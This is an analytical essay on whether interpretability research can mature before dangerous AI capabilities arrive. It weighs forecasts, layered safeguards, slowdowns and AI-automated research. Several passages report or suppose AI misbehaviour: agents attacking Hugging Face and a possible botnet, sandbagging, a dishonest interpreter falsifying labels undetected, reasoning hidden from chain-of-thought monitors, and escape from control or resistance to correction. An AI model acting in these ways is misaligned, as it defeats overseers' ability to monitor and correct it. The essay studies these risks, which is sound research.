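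- AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.
- These systems will be central to the economy, technology and national security. They will act so independently that it would be unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they work.
- Behaviour alone can't reliably reveal deception. Amodei compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.
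- Interpretability will probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years.
- Nobody can stop AI progress, but people can change the order in which they develop things.

Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035. If these dates hold, the brain scan would arrive at least two and perhaps as many as nine years after the systems it was supposed to check.

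The premise that total ignorance is unacceptable does not establish that a reliable scan is necessary. Researchers can already explain some of what models do, and how much more they need to explain depends on what other protection is available.

Amodei wanted companies, academics and independent researchers to put more effort into interpretability. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It also planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that value explanations, and Amodei told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. He thought governments should make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones were acting responsibly.

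He also proposed using export controls on advanced chips to gain time. The controls could give the US and other democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and they could spend part of it on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. But a two-year wait starting at the end of 2027 would finish a few months before the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, so interpretability would have to speed up as well. Companies would also have to agree to wait, and Amodei doubted they would, even within democratic countries. He thought compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the likeliest source of such evidence.

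### The race by December 2026

So far, Amodei's capability forecast has held up better than Anthropic's interpretability goal. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors.

The goal looks ambitious whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year, because Lindsey's team doesn't yet trust its newer tools as a main line of defence and the AuditBench agent missed many planted behaviours even with the best tool. It is too early to judge the forecast of 5 to 10 years.

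Amodei's expectation about evidence has held up less well. In September he called for slower development, citing the acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. People got this evidence of danger mainly from the agents' transcripts, without reading any activations, but only after a real attack.

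### How soon dangerous capabilities could arrive

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

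Their main evidence is a METR study of Anthropic. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level.

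METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end, there was hardly any acceleration. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the speed-up, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable results, so the score may be a weaker measure of performance on tasks that require judgement.

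Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI accelerating progress this much by November. The surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to be cautious about the group's next forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

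*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports much later dates. The survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. Different definitions can't explain much of the disagreement, because outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, but to close the gap its members would have to move their dates about 20 years earlier in response to a few months of news.

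The choice of forecast decides whether Amodei's scan is late:

| Forecast | Date | Scan ready in 2030 | Scan ready in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 3 years late | 8 years late |
| Median superforecaster, AI ahead of professionals | 2047 | 17 years early | 12 years early |
| Median expert, AI ahead of professionals | 2050 | 20 years early | 15 years early |

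Evidence since the spring favours earlier dates than the panel's, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish a date of 2027. Dangerous capabilities could also arrive before either milestone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face couldn't replace the best human researchers, and Amodei's botnet would not require agents able to do so.

Nobody has a comparable measurement for interpretability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. None of these would show what share of a model's problems interpretability methods could detect, so researchers can't tell whether interpretability is catching up with capabilities or falling further behind.

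### Relying on other safeguards

Neel Nanda doesn't think safety should depend on understanding models before they develop dangerous capabilities. Henry quotes Nanda's view that interpretability is "not the one thing that will save us", and Amodei also writes in his 2025 essay that it isn't the only tool. Each safeguard can be incomplete if several together prevent harm.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument of this kind. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (aims their developers didn't intend) that affects all their behaviour. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe. These include automated monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes, none of which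 requires a full account of the model.

Some other safeguards have also progressed faster than interpretability. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned to build a system by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them, and it finished in October 2026. But the system tests filters meant to stop people from getting help with making biological or chemical weapons, and can't reveal whether a model has dangerous aims of its own.

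The layers may also weaken as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these capabilities could change suddenly as models grow. The AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade.

Written reasoning is probably the clearest case. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If this pattern continues, improvements in pretraining will make models more capable and also leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

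Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning catches 90% of dangerous actions, and a second monitor that reads its activations catches half of the rest, so 5% get through. If newer models write down less of their reasoning and the first monitor catches only 40%, the same activation monitor lets through 30%. To bring the total back to 5%, the activation monitor would have to catch about 92% of what the first monitor misses, instead of 50%. Other safeguards can make complete understanding unnecessary, but if they get worse, partial understanding has to improve to maintain the same protection.

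### Slowing down or stopping

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment long before ChatGPT, thinks the necessary understanding won't come in time. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI says alignment research is very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It therefore made its main goal an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand the problem far better. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers propose that the US and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and verifies compliance by tracking AI chips.

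MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also disputes how much a scan would achieve even if it arrived before dangerous capabilities. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that discovering that a moderately powerful AI is planning to kill people doesn't show anyone how to build a more powerful one that isn't. If the company that discovered this shelved its model, a less careful competitor could build another. A scan would therefore have to come with a way to fix the problems it finds, and rivals would have to be willing to use both. Amodei would presumably reply that clear evidence could persuade governments to restrain those rivals.

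The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion about timing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The group wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, the group would want US companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

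In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he now favours slowing down, which in 2025 he thought was nearly impossible. His September essay says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models can show them, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

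Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time researchers need. An American lead might give them one or two years, while many years would probably require an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doesn't know exactly how long the work would take either, but that uncertainty is a reason to prefer a plan that could last longer.

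A company may hesitate to stop alone even if it thinks everyone should. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, illustrates why with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, the careful company makes matters worse by leaving the race. This assumes the company really is safer, which its competitors may also believe about themselves. A coordinated slowdown avoids the problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American rules alone would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker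 American models to learn from and less to steal.

### What a six-week delay gains

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for its competitors. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. Amodei later announced, in November, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no incident prompted this delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

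The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length. The effect is small because other research continues during those weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities even less.

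Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new model. The group estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends as law would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are all medians with wide uncertainty.

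The estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't reflect every purpose of the delay. Anthropic's staff still gain six weeks to improve alignment and security before they start training that model. They could, for example, fix a known weakness in a monitor, which would make the new model safer. But a gain of three days or even six weeks makes little difference to a research programme that may need several more years.

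### Letting AI do the research

AI might shorten those years. In 2025, Amodei described using AI to label features and said Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search for circuits. He expected a single model to contain millions of them. AI agents have since labelled neurons and audited models that had hidden flaws.

AI can help interpretability arrive before dangerous capabilities only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up capabilities. Suppose interpretability needs another five years at the human pace and dangerous capabilities need two. If AI doubles the speed of both, interpretability takes two and a half years and dangerous capabilities take one, so interpretability still comes second. To come first, interpretability would have to speed up more than two and a half times as much as capabilities.

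Capability research has an advantage here, because an AI can run a benchmark after every change and keep whatever raises the score. Some interpretability work offers similar feedback. For example, an AI could try thousands of ways to estimate an AlgZoo network's accuracy from its weights and compare each estimate with the measured accuracy. Methods for detecting whether a model intends to deceive someone are much harder to score, because researchers have few examples where they know the answer.

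This also makes it hard to check an AI that does the work. Anthropic already trains Claude to turn its own internal activity into text. If the model being studied had hidden aims, the copy writing the descriptions might share them. A dishonest interpreter would need to falsify only a few labels. If it labeled 10 million features and falsified 100 of the labels, people who checked a random 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of finding a false one. Their sample would show that the labels were accurate on average, which could be true even if the interpreter was dishonest.

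Researchers don't have to rely on the interpreter's honesty if it gives them evidence they can check. They can verify a proof without trusting its author, and they can test a prediction about ablating a component by ablating it. But proofs have worked only for tiny networks, and an experiment tests only the effects that researchers thought to look for. An older, more trusted model could also check a newer one, although it may be less able to spot a sophisticated error.

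In its risk report, Anthropic considers whether models might engage in "diffuse sandbagging", which means deliberately doing poor work in many small ways. The company judges that other measures are likely to prevent this from leading to catastrophe when it results from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about whether Claude models are trustworthy.

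A superhuman AI researcher would be the most helpful AI for interpretability, but Lifland and colleagues say companies aren't on track to align one. If researchers wait for it, they will depend on the kind of system they wanted to understand before relying on it. They would do better to automate as much interpretability work as possible with models that can't yet do as much damage.

Amodei's waiting period could help with this. As he describes it, the rule stops a company from using a new model to make future models more capable, but not from using it for safety research. Interpretability researchers could have the best available AI to themselves for the first two weeks, or for the first two or three months under the law he proposes. Unlike delaying both kinds of research equally, this would speed up interpretability research relative to capabilities research.

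### Whether interpretability speeds up capabilities

Understanding a model may also help people build a more powerful one. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that basic discoveries about networks can easily suggest ways to improve them. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing a small trusted group any work with a high potential to advance capabilities.

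There is at least one example of such influence. Interpretability research had identified induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested existing alternatives to the transformer on a task modelled on these heads, found that the alternatives struggled, and designed one that could do the task.

Amodei's plan to use interpretability commercially is a less direct case. A bank might adopt a model because the model's decisions can be explained, even if the model is no more capable. But the revenue could pay for the next training run, and Amodei was inviting competitors to join in.

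Even a small speedup could matter, judging by the AI Futures Project's estimate for the training delay. If dangerous capabilities were two years away and interpretability made progress towards them 1% faster, they would arrive about a week sooner. That would lose more time than the six-week delay gained. Nobody has measured the actual effect, which could be far below 1% and varies between projects. A probe that detects cheating does little to help developers design a better architecture, whereas a general theory of why networks learn well might help them a lot. This is a reason to publish selectively, and it applies more strongly to full understanding than to monitoring tools.

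### A threshold or a matter of degree

In his 2025 essay, Amodei contrasts a world where people solve interpretability before powerful AI arrives with one where they solve it afterwards, as if each event had a specific date. But he also writes that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes researchers better at finding problems.

A simple calculation supports the second reading. Suppose each new generation of models has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and developers fix every flaw their scan finds. Over five generations, a scan that catches 30% of flaws leaves about a 30% chance of releasing at least one flawed model. A scan that catches 60% lowers this to 18%, and one that catches 90% lowers it to 5%. Each improvement in the scan reduces the risk, and there is no threshold it must reach before it helps. Henry similarly argues that reading models is worthwhile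 whether the odds of catastrophe are high or low, although the odds should affect how much people spend on it.

Understanding a system before it becomes dangerous matters more when nobody can undo the harm. Anthropic's risk report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. If an agent deletes files that a company has backed up, investigators can still study the agent afterwards and developers can fix the cause before it happens again. If an AI permanently escaped human control, nobody could use an explanation found afterwards, so developers would need to detect the problem beforehand with whatever tools they had at the time.

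Companies might not know how close they are to dangerous capabilities. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans that let companies continue until they can't convince auditors that a model is safe. It compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. The auditors would also have little basis for a judgement, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, too, now says rules against dangerous deployments may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research.

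A threshold for irreversible harm still doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. Before giving an AI control of its own training, for example, a company would need good evidence that the AI wouldn't use that control to resist correction. The company wouldn't need to know how the model forms plurals or remembers which sport an athlete plays, but it would have to rule out a behaviour that may never have appeared in a test.
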